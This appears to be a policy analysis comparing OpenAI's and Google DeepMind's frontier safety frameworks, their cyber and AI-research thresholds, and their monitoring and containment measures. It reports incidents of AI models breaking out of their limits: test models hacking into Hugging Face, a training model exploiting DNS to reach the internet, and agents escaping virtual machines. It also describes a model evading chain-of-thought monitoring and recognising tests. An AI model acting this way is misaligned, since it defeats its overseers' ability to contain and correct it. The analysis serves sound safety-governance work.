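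For self-improvement, High means that the model's impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career ...", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Critical means that the model can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of the step from its model o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed. This implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

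This speed test is much harder to pass than Anthropic's, which requires only a doubling. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a 9-fold scale-up, so a year at five times the normal rate would bring

9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 59,049,

compared with 81 at twice the normal rate. The two companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but a developer could well pass Anthropic's test while far below OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's fixed baseline at least spares it from arguing about what progress would have been without AI in each later year. It still has to decide how much of any speed-up the model caused.

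### What each level requires

| Level and type of safeguard | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High: security | Controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | The same |
| High: misuse | Safeguards that meet the High standard before outside release | None listed |
| High: misalignment | Safeguards that meet the High standard for large-scale internal use | None listed |
| High: wider measures | Contributions to better policies and tools for cyberdefence | None listed |
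| Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | The same |

The High security standard is a list of practices such as layered defences, strict limits on staff access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI aligns these practices with general information security standards rather than RAND's levels, so it is hard to tell which class of attacker the practices should stop.

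To meet the misuse standard, OpenAI must establish at least one of three claims for every plausible route to severe harm: that users cannot get the model to help them, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. For misalignment, OpenAI can argue five possible claims: that the model cannot act autonomously, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that human and AI overseers would catch it, or that it has no means of doing harm in its environment.

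OpenAI's requirements for High in cybersecurity include all its requirements for High in self-improvement, so the nine possible pairs of ratings lead to only four responses. A model below High on both scales has no requirements to meet. A model at High in self-improvement alone needs the security controls. A model at High in cybersecurity needs the full set of cybersecurity safeguards, whether or not it is also at High in self-improvement. If either rating is Critical, as in the other five combinations, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified the missing standards. The rules add no safeguards for a model at High on both scales, even if that combination is more dangerous than the High cybersecurity rating alone.

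If a model reached High only in self-improvement, OpenAI's own researchers would use it heavily, perhaps to write the code that trains its successor, yet the self-improvement row contains no misalignment safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misalignment inside the company, but raised concerns about the thresholds, above all the one for cyber, because no other category triggers misalignment safeguards. It also expressed doubt that the framework was much of a commitment, since OpenAI rarely specified how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked.

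OpenAI treats the High level in self-improvement mainly as a milestone by which it expects to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. The level is supposed to provide lead time, but the framework contains no measure of whether the company has used that time well.

OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, or that it forecasts will, whether or not it plans to release the model. These safeguards must hold up against malicious insiders, outside attackers and the model itself. The framework does not include a standard for Critical, and its appendix covers only High. In April 2025, OpenAI had no model at Critical and expected to update the framework before it had one.

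### Clauses that depend on a second ability

No clause makes the cyber requirements depend on self-improvement, or the reverse. A few clauses depend on a second ability, but always one from the research categories. One of these clauses applies to models that are at High or above in any tracked category and that can and do undermine their own safeguards, for example by deceiving their overseers or planting flaws in safety code. OpenAI's argument for its safeguards must then hold up against this behaviour as well.

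The definition of autonomous replication, by contrast, keeps the categories separate. It covers only models that can survive, copy themselves and gather resources "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that hacked into servers to copy itself would therefore belong under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same risk twice, but it places a danger created by two abilities under only one of them.

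OpenAI can also relax its safeguards one category at a time. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements "in that capability area". It must first rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Because misalignment safeguards are part of the cyber row, lowering the cyber requirements could also weaken the protection around a model that does AI research. OpenAI might catch this when it assesses overall risk, if it looks beyond cyber.

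The release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, with a High rating in cybersecurity, led to a dispute about whether that rating alone required safeguards against misalignment, or only did so alongside long-range autonomy. OpenAI's list of safeguards requires them for large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity and mentions no other condition. In describing the risk, however, OpenAI writes that models able to bypass closed test environments or monitoring could compromise its control of "all other risks" when they also have long-range autonomy. The unconditional reading fits the wording of the requirement better, although the description of the risk gives the other reading some support. The practical difference is limited because OpenAI accepts proof that a model cannot act autonomously as one way to meet the misalignment standard. A model without autonomy could therefore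 pass on either reading, but only the unconditional reading obliges OpenAI to make that argument in its safeguards report. The unconditional reading is also safer, because OpenAI considered the threat model for long-range autonomy too immature for a tracked category, which makes autonomy a poor condition for deciding whether a safeguard applies.

OpenAI's description of the risk matters for coupling even if it creates no obligation. Anthropic treats automated research as the capability that makes every other danger arrive sooner, while OpenAI says here that hacking skill, combined with autonomy, could defeat the safeguards against every other danger. That reasoning would support an upstream trigger that starts from cyber, under which a model good enough at hacking would also need stronger protection for its AI research work. The only step OpenAI takes in that direction is to include misalignment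 safeguards in the cyber row.

### Separate tiers in the framework for regulators

OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new framework adopts the lower bar for harm in California's law and sorts risks into four categories: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Self-improvement has no category of its own, but OpenAI lists it as a possible source of loss of control, along with misalignment and deception.

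| Tier | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Completes complex tasks reliably but falls short of expert humans; deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Substantially helps small organisations by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) |
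| 3 | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks given only a high-level goal | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion |

Tiers 2 and 3 for cyber offence largely repeat High and Critical from the Preparedness Framework. The tiers for loss of control are quite different from the self-improvement levels, because they measure how well a model works and how well it evades monitoring, not the pace of AI research. A model that greatly accelerated research but was bad at evading its monitors would not clearly reach Tier 2, even though it might well reach High in self-improvement.

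The second framework groups research skill with stealth and treats hacking separately. The separation is not complete, because the Tier 2 examples for loss of control include inserting hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review and exploiting gaps in monitoring systems. These are close to cyber skills, so a model that became better at hacking might rise on both scales. But a higher cyber tier does not by itself change a model's loss-of-control tier.

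OpenAI reviews the tier in each category, adds a safety margin and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than tying each tier to a fixed set of safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced it enough. For models used only inside the company, the framework applies only in some cases, and then to the risk that a model will evade its overseers. Another part of the framework partly covers theft of unreleased models by describing how OpenAI protects their weights.

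### From High to Critical in seven months

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI expected some upcoming models to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating in February 2026 and later gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The warning for Critical was much shorter. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. OpenAI tightened its controls on network access, tools and model weights, and set up monitoring of all Astra's activity as an agent, including in training. If a monitor detected something dangerous in the model's reasoning, it would alert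 security staff, who could interrupt the work.

The finding was still preliminary, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out, and OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI had written in its May framework that it sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. With Astra, it instead strengthened the safeguards and left the rating open. It paused only the internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result. But without a published Critical standard, outsiders could not tell whether those controls would have been enough for work to continue after a final rating.

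That rating came on 1 September, when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in the post *Path to Astra*. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra and then trained a version for security work, which it introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This version is also rated Critical, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

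OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes a release to selected, approved customers of a programme called Daybreak Red, with monitoring for actions that a user isn't authorised to take and blocks on the most dangerous kinds of help. OpenAI also tested whether the model would leave alone a vulnerable service that was outside its assigned task. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 99.93 per cent of tests without special instructions, and ETV Bharat gives 94.49 per cent for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell from about one test in 18 to about one in 1,400, but an agent that runs many thousands of tasks would still sometimes fail if it behaved the same way in real use.

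OpenAI has also used GPT-6 Cyber on its own systems, including its model-training infrastructure. In controlled tests, agents running GPT-6 Cyber and other models chained several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. In response, OpenAI patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. A model could use the same skill to escape from a training environment, or OpenAI could use it to find and fix such flaws first.

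These cyber ratings do not measure how close the same models are to the self-improvement levels. In its August post on Astra, OpenAI assessed only cyber capability. In September it claimed to have an "automated research intern", which suggests a system near High, either above or below it. An intern sounds more junior than the mid-career engineer in the definition of High, but that definition concerns the total impact on researchers, and many cheap interns might help each researcher as much as one experienced assistant. An intern is certainly far from the superhuman research scientist that would mark Critical.

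A model like Astra has already reached Critical in cybersecurity, so a High rating in self-improvement would require no additional safeguards. The rating would matter more for a research model with weak cyber skills, because it would be the only reason the model needed strong security.

### The training pauses and the announced rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for a broader slowdown: the preliminary cyber finding on Astra, and a separate incident in July in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, for models it was preparing for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

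The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that many research workloads involving Astra or cyber remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, set no date for resuming them. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that the pauses would last as long as it took to meet the new requirements.

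Concern about hacking led OpenAI to delay training new models, because a model that can break out of its environment makes training itself dangerous. OpenAI in effect let cyber capability restrict its AI research, although no written rule requires a company to do this when a model gets a high cyber rating.

The company announced on the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the old thresholds. The most concrete new measure, described in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), is a set of classifiers that OpenAI now runs on a model's internal activity at every token. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying, and the monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent more computing. It had not been running on the model that broke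 into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what that model could do.

The rule for when to use the monitoring departs from the 2025 framework. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning on models "at Sol capability and above", as Constantin puts it, meaning those at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could fall under this rule because of its general ability, whatever its ratings in individual categories. The rule would probably cover a model just below High in both cyber and self-improvement, even though the framework's own levels would require no safeguards for it.

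On September 20, a research model in training exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused for a second time, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the systems that run the models, so each research team does not have to build its own.

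### Judging the protections together

OpenAI described its new process on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now passes through three stages: research, in which staff train and test it in closed environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, which makes it available to outsiders. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

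OpenAI has four layers of protection and shifts the emphasis between them as a model advances. During training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on closed environments and monitoring. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack this containment by trying to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they are isolated from. The test can therefore get harder as OpenAI's models get better at hacking, although a new model might be better at it than the models testing its containment.

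Once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and other internal systems. That access weakens containment, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, real-time monitoring and controls on the systems around it. IT之家 reports that the main worries at this stage are leaks of sensitive data and models that bypass security restrictions.

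At every stage, reviewers ask whether "the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This is closer to one overall risk judgement than to separate thresholds. A reviewer can consider that a model is good at both hacking and AI research, and that employees want it to work on its successor's code. The reviewer could then demand stronger protections than the cyber row of the Preparedness Framework requires, or refuse the access. Considering access is an improvement, because the same two abilities are much less dangerous in an isolated test than in a company's main codebase.

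It is hard to know from outside whether reviewers do this. OpenAI has not tied the new process to a stated combination of ratings, and its Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who make recommendations under the Preparedness Framework, "may" review the decisions but does not necessarily do so. The process has had some visible effect. OpenAI cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pauses as examples of slowing down when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

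At the end of November, OpenAI proposed applying a similar idea across the industry. Developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold of general capability, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which it considers the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its model's behaviour well enough.

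A general threshold of this kind would cover models that are good at many things, including those just below the specific levels for cyber and self-improvement. It would be less reliable for models specialized in one area. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training a version of Astra for security work. Such training can make a model far better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text in general, so OpenAI would still need a separate cyber test to detect the improvement.

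## Google DeepMind: cyber as misuse, machine-learning research joined to misalignment

Google DeepMind's framework links AI research to misalignment and treats cyber separately, as a misuse risk. OpenAI does almost the opposite at its High level, where the cyber rules include safeguards against misalignment but the self-improvement rules don't. The choice of where to address misalignment matters most inside a company, where a model with strong hacking skills may be working on its successor's code.

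Google DeepMind's current Frontier Safety Framework is version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. The company still listed it as the newest version in late July, and no later one seems to have appeared.

### Critical and tracked levels

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and defines the level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. That set can include more than one kind of ability. If Google found a path to severe harm that took moderate skill at both hacking and AI research, the method would produce a joint threshold. Version 3.1 of the framework has no joint threshold for the two.

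Version 3.1 added a second type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. The company announcement *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) describes the aim as spotting less extreme risks sooner. Unlike an alert threshold, which only warns of a critical level ahead, a tracked level has its own, lighter assessment and safeguards.

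Google has set only two tracked levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for stealth. Cyber has none, so a model that could help with damaging but less than severe attacks reaches no cyber level. It is hard to know which attacks count as severe because Google, unlike OpenAI, doesn't define severe harm by a number of deaths or dollars. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk), a newsletter post by a member of the research group GovAI, makes a similar complaint about the two weapons levels, which differ little except in the words "significant" and "severe".

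### One cyber level and two research levels

| Critical level | Definition | Recommended security | Safeguards on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to increase the expected harm "at severe scale" | Security level 2+ | For outside release: for example, safety training, monitoring, user verification, jailbreak patching and bug bounties |
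| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3 | For outside release and high-risk internal use: for example, limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits, alignment training and measures against large-scale misuse |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | Can take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | Security level 4 | The same as for acceleration |

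"Uplift" means help beyond what an attacker could get without generative AI. In its earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind modelled cyber risk as how much a model, built into a larger AI system, could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. Cheaper attacks are dangerous even if they are no more sophisticated, because attackers can afford more of them.

None of the definitions contains a number, so "substantially" could mean Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up or something smaller. Version 1.0 did give an example for its lower research level, a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress.

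The acceleration level also depends on past use. On a literal reading, a newly trained model cannot reach it, however capable, because nobody has yet used the model to speed up AI research. An expected speed-up, by contrast, is enough to meet Anthropic's test. Google relies on alert thresholds for earlier warning. Without them, the stronger security would be required only after the acceleration had happened.

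How demanding the automation level is depends on how one reads the word "any". If the model must be able to replace whichever capabilities team one picks, the level is about as demanding as Anthropic's substitution test. If replacing one team is enough, a model could reach the level much sooner by automating a small team with unusually routine work. The first reading fits better with Google's explanation, which describes a model that could quickly lead to abilities far beyond the other critical levels.

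Security level 2+ is Google's addition to RAND's scale. It starts from SL2, the level version 3.0 recommended for cyber, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks, simulated attacks by advanced hackers and a 24-hour response team. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but it stops at 2+ because it thinks that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

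Google recommends security level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research. It doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, which would make stolen weights less valuable by themselves. For a model that fully automates the research, it recommends level 4 despite the drawbacks of tighter security.

Each security level builds on the one below, so a model that reached both the cyber level and the acceleration level would need security level 3, the same as if it had reached only the acceleration level.

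All of these security levels are recommendations to the whole field. Google can accept weaker security for a model if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches how other companies protect similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

### Why research sits with misalignment

Version 1.0 of the framework, from May 2024, had two cyber levels, two AI research levels and a separate level for autonomy. One cyber level covered automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the other covered helping amateurs carry out severe attacks. By version 3.0, in September 2025, Google had adopted its current single cyber level and two research levels, and had put misalignment in its own section, which it called "illustrative only".

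That section had two levels. A model reached the first if it understood its own situation well enough, and was stealthy enough, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards. It reached the second if Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Version 3.1 keeps the first level almost word for word as the Stealth and Situational Awareness tracked level, and adds conditions that a model must meet before Google accepts the risk. It omits the second level, for which Google had described the safeguards as future work.

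Version 3.1 places the stealth level and the two research levels in one domain. frontierrisk presumes that Google merged them because their threat models and safeguards are similar. Flynn and colleagues had already given a reason in 2025: a model this good at AI research might act without direction, and a company would probably use it to develop and deploy its other models. A model in that position would have many chances to sabotage its successors.

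The merger couples research to misalignment in one direction. Once a model reaches a research level, the possible safeguards include alignment training, audits and monitoring, even if the model has shown no stealth ability, but stealth ability does not count toward reaching a research level. The two are different abilities, although Google describes the levels as tiers, with stealth at the bottom and research higher up. A model could be mediocre at research and very good at deceiving its overseers, and it would then get only the lighter treatment meant for less than severe harm, which is an odd category for a significant loss of human control.

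frontierrisk considers the stealth level arguably the most important one to get right, and criticises its definition as vague, with no indication of which tests would decide whether a model has reached it. Cyber tests are an obvious candidate. A model that can break into a well-defended network has some of the skills it would need to get around its own monitoring. Google could use the results as evidence of stealth, but the framework does not require it to.

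Because Google treats cyber as misuse, a model that reaches only the cyber level requires safeguards on its use for outside release, but not for use inside the company. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address misuse by employees. That may be right, but these measures do not address a model that hacks on its own initiative, which Google would have to catch through the stealth level. Google also does not require deployment safeguards during further development, in either domain. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested at the time.

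### Links between the domains

One of Google's reasons for securing research-capable models is that someone with unrestricted access to a model at the acceleration level could progress to "yet more powerful models and other critical capabilities", which would include cyber uplift. This is the reasoning behind an upstream trigger, and Google acts on it by recommending stronger security and listing measures against large-scale misuse among the possible safeguards. A full upstream trigger would also require the cyber safeguards by name.

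Version 1.0 came closer to describing an interaction between research and other capabilities. Google wrote that a mismanaged research model could help malicious actors develop their own AI, which could increase the harm from misuse if AI models by then had capabilities like those in the other critical levels. In this account, the danger of the research capability depended partly on whether capabilities such as hacking already existed. Google gave this as a reason for having a research level but did not make it a rule.

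Google does not, in turn, mention AI research in its case for light security on cyber models, although faster research could undermine that case. Google relies on society adapting after a theft, but in the research rows it warns that the theft of a model that accelerates AI could affect "society's ability to adapt". A single model with both abilities would get the higher security level anyway. The difficulty arises when one model does the research and another, guarded at level 2+, does the hacking. Faster research might leave less time to adapt to the theft of the second model, though it might also speed up the automated defences that Google is counting on. Google may adjust its recommendations as its understanding changes, but no rule requires it to reconsider the security of cyber models when a model reaches a research level.

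The two domains also share some underlying skills. Google's risk assessments cover "cross-cutting capabilities such as agency, tool use, reasoning, and scientific understanding". An agent that can sustain a long task will probably be better at both breaking into networks and running machine-learning experiments, so an improvement in agency should affect both sets of tests. Version 3.1 has no level for any of these skills. OpenAI, by contrast, has a rule for long-range autonomy when it occurs alongside a High capability. Google had an autonomy level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware, but version 3.0 no longer included it.

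### A model just below both levels

In its inherent risk assessment, Google first compares what a model could do without safeguards to the critical and tracked levels. The residual risk assessment then covers the danger that remains once safeguards are in place.

Google does not require a residual assessment for a model that has reached no level. It deems the model's risk acceptable for development and deployment because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This inference is reasonable if every important path to harm has its own level, but it fails for a path that depends on two moderate abilities, because Google has no level for the combination.

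Even when a model gets a residual assessment, Google may not consider its abilities together. Google judges the safeguards adequate if they reduce the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level for the critical and tracked capability levels the model has reached. If a model is over the cyber level and just under a research level, that test would not include its research ability.

Alert thresholds offer some protection when a model is just below both critical levels, but Google now describes them only as "marginally earlier" than those levels. Version 1.0 had a more definite buffer. Google aimed to design tests that a model would pass before it came within three months of fine-tuning, or a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms), of a critical level. Outsiders can check a fixed buffer more easily, although three months may be far too long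 or too short when the pace of progress changes.

The stealth level might do more to bring hacking and research into the same assessment. A model that is nearly at the cyber level and nearly at a research level could well be able to learn how Google oversees it and avoid basic checks. If it reached the stealth level, Google would periodically assess its misalignment risk, and could take into account its abilities, its tendencies and the company's defences. The assessment would also cover high-risk internal uses (those that, by Google's definition, could enable severe threats), such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. Reviewers would then have good reason to consider hacking and research together. However, they would be assessing what the model might do by itself, not what a customer might do with both abilities.

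Much therefore depends on who makes these judgements. frontierrisk praises the tracked levels and the stronger security, but calls the new section on governance thin. Google does not explain there who makes which decision, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The framework provides for outside experts "as needed", but does not specify when they would be needed or what information they would receive. Google does not seem to have replied directly, but it has since published a much fuller assessment of its newest model, which partly meets frontierrisk's request for more detail about overall risk.

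### How close Gemini 4 Argon is to each level

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and published a safety report with it. In the executive summary, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for cyber and for biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth. Google does not list either of the two research levels there. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating parts of the work with humans still involved.

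Those two findings about research are compatible. Suppose that AI makes a fifth of the work on a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes

0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82

of its former time, a speed-up of only about 1.2. The remaining human work limits the gain, however fast the automated part becomes.

Argon thus appears nearer to the cyber level than to either research level. "Approaching" does not specify how close it is, and thezvi found the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". The benchmark scores that Google publicised do not settle how close it is either. Argon scored 68 per cent on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cyber, got the same score. But repairing a flaw differs from attacking a defended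 network, so the tie does not show that the two models are equally dangerous.

On AI research, The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model scored 77.9 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks. It also describes an early demonstration in which a team of Argon agents freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres. This could help AI development by making more computing capacity available, but improving one component is far from replacing a research team.

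At launch, Google limited Argon to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme, with wider access to follow. Hindustan Times quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that these defenders and Google's internal teams would get the model without its cyber guardrails. This makes sense for people who repair software, and the framework allows it because reaching the cyber level would not require safeguards on internal use. But The Indian Express reports that Google's engineers use Argon every day for tasks such as debugging and designing algorithms. If any of them use the unguarded version to develop AI, a model that may be close to the cyber level is being used for AI research without cyber safeguards.

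In that situation, Google would depend on its protections against misalignment. It has built a platform for monitoring and responding to its agents, and it avoids training models against the monitors because that could teach them to hide their reasoning. thezvi reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often evade monitoring of it when it has an incentive to, though its performance on hard tasks drops somewhat. The second misalignment level in version 3.0 was meant for models that monitoring could no longer control, and version 3.1 does not replace it. Argon is also much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

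The Argon report adds broad assessments of research automation at Google DeepMind, the risk of losing control of its models, and the models' alignment. It places all three under loss of control and keeps the cyber assessment under misuse. Reviewers of the loss-of-control risk could still consider hacking skill, and for a model like Argon they should. thezvi thinks such broad assessments work well in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. thezvi also thinks the decisions at all three companies have seemed reasonable so far, but that none of the companies is willing to commit to anything.

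## Whether the two capabilities arrive together

So far, cyber capability has come first, at Google and elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions against their models' hacking skills months before announcing that a model had reached a threshold for AI research. But "arriving together" can mean that models better at one ability tend to be better at the other, that the same training produces both, or that models reach the two thresholds at about the same time. The evidence is good for the first claim and fair for the second. Neither implies the third, because the two abilities can improve together while a company sets a much higher threshold for one of them.

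### Correlated scores

Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). (Epoch's description of its method counts 15 benchmarks and gives the last two figures the other way round, but the difference is small either way.)

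Researchers often summarise such correlations with a principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the scores, called the first component, that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If every pair among *k* tests had the same correlation *r*, the first component would explain

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

of the variance. For 20 unrelated tests that is only 5 per cent, and for a large number of correlated tests it is close to *r* itself.

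Estimates of how much of the variation in models' test scores a single factor explains vary widely. Epoch AI has an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one capability score. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component of the underlying data explains about half the variance, which implies a typical correlation between benchmarks of roughly 0.5. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and found one factor that explained 75 per cent. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models on cognitive tasks that people also take, and found that the main factor explained only 39 per cent, with weak signs of a second dimension. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a similar conflict between two 2023 studies, one of which found three factors and the other one. It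 argues that tests have to cover most of the relevant abilities before anyone can draw conclusions about how those abilities are structured.

No one seems to have published a direct correlation between hacking scores and AI research scores. Programming and mathematics tests account for much of Epoch's first component, but the benchmarks that make up 80 per cent of it include no hacking tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked only at cyber tasks and found that one component explained 95 per cent of the variance. So a model that does well on one kind of hacking test will probably do well on the others, although the analysis covered only ten models and did not show whether such a model would also be good at AI research.

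The passage of time also inflates the correlations. Epoch points out that a 2019 model and a 2025 model will rank in the same order on almost any test. This would be true even if the two abilities were unrelated and companies simply improved both every year. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes a related distinction between how many things a model can do and how correlated those abilities are. A model that can both hack and do research shows that the two abilities can coexist, but not that one leads to the other.

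Even if AI research and cyber capabilities are correlated only because both improve over time, the correlation matters for the argument about thresholds, since a company that improves everything each year will eventually have a model with both. But the correlation does not show whether the company could improve one and hold back the other.

### Shared causes

Epoch offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only in a contingent world could a company build a good research assistant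 without also making it better at hacking.

Epoch found a hint of the contingent world in its second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them were versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had apparently not made its models exceptional at mathematics. But this gives little reason to expect hacking and AI research capabilities to arrive separately. Both involve a great deal of agentic coding, so a company that concentrated on it would probably improve both.

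Tests of the two capabilities show how much they have in common. In ExploitGym, a model receives a description of a real software flaw and has to use the flaw to run its own code on the target, which it proves by retrieving a secret string. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, lists OpenAI's tests for self-improvement. In one, the model receives code and logs from failed experiments and has to find the cause of the failure. In another, it has to write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version and produces the same output. Both kinds of work require a model to read unfamiliar code, work out why it behaves as it does, and try ideas until an automatic check succeeds.

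The ability to work autonomously for long periods also helps with both AI research and cyber tasks. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that its score on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin called the ability to work for extended periods the "forcing function" behind the cyber gains. When OpenAI first warned about Astra in August 2026, it reported significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity from the same round of tests.

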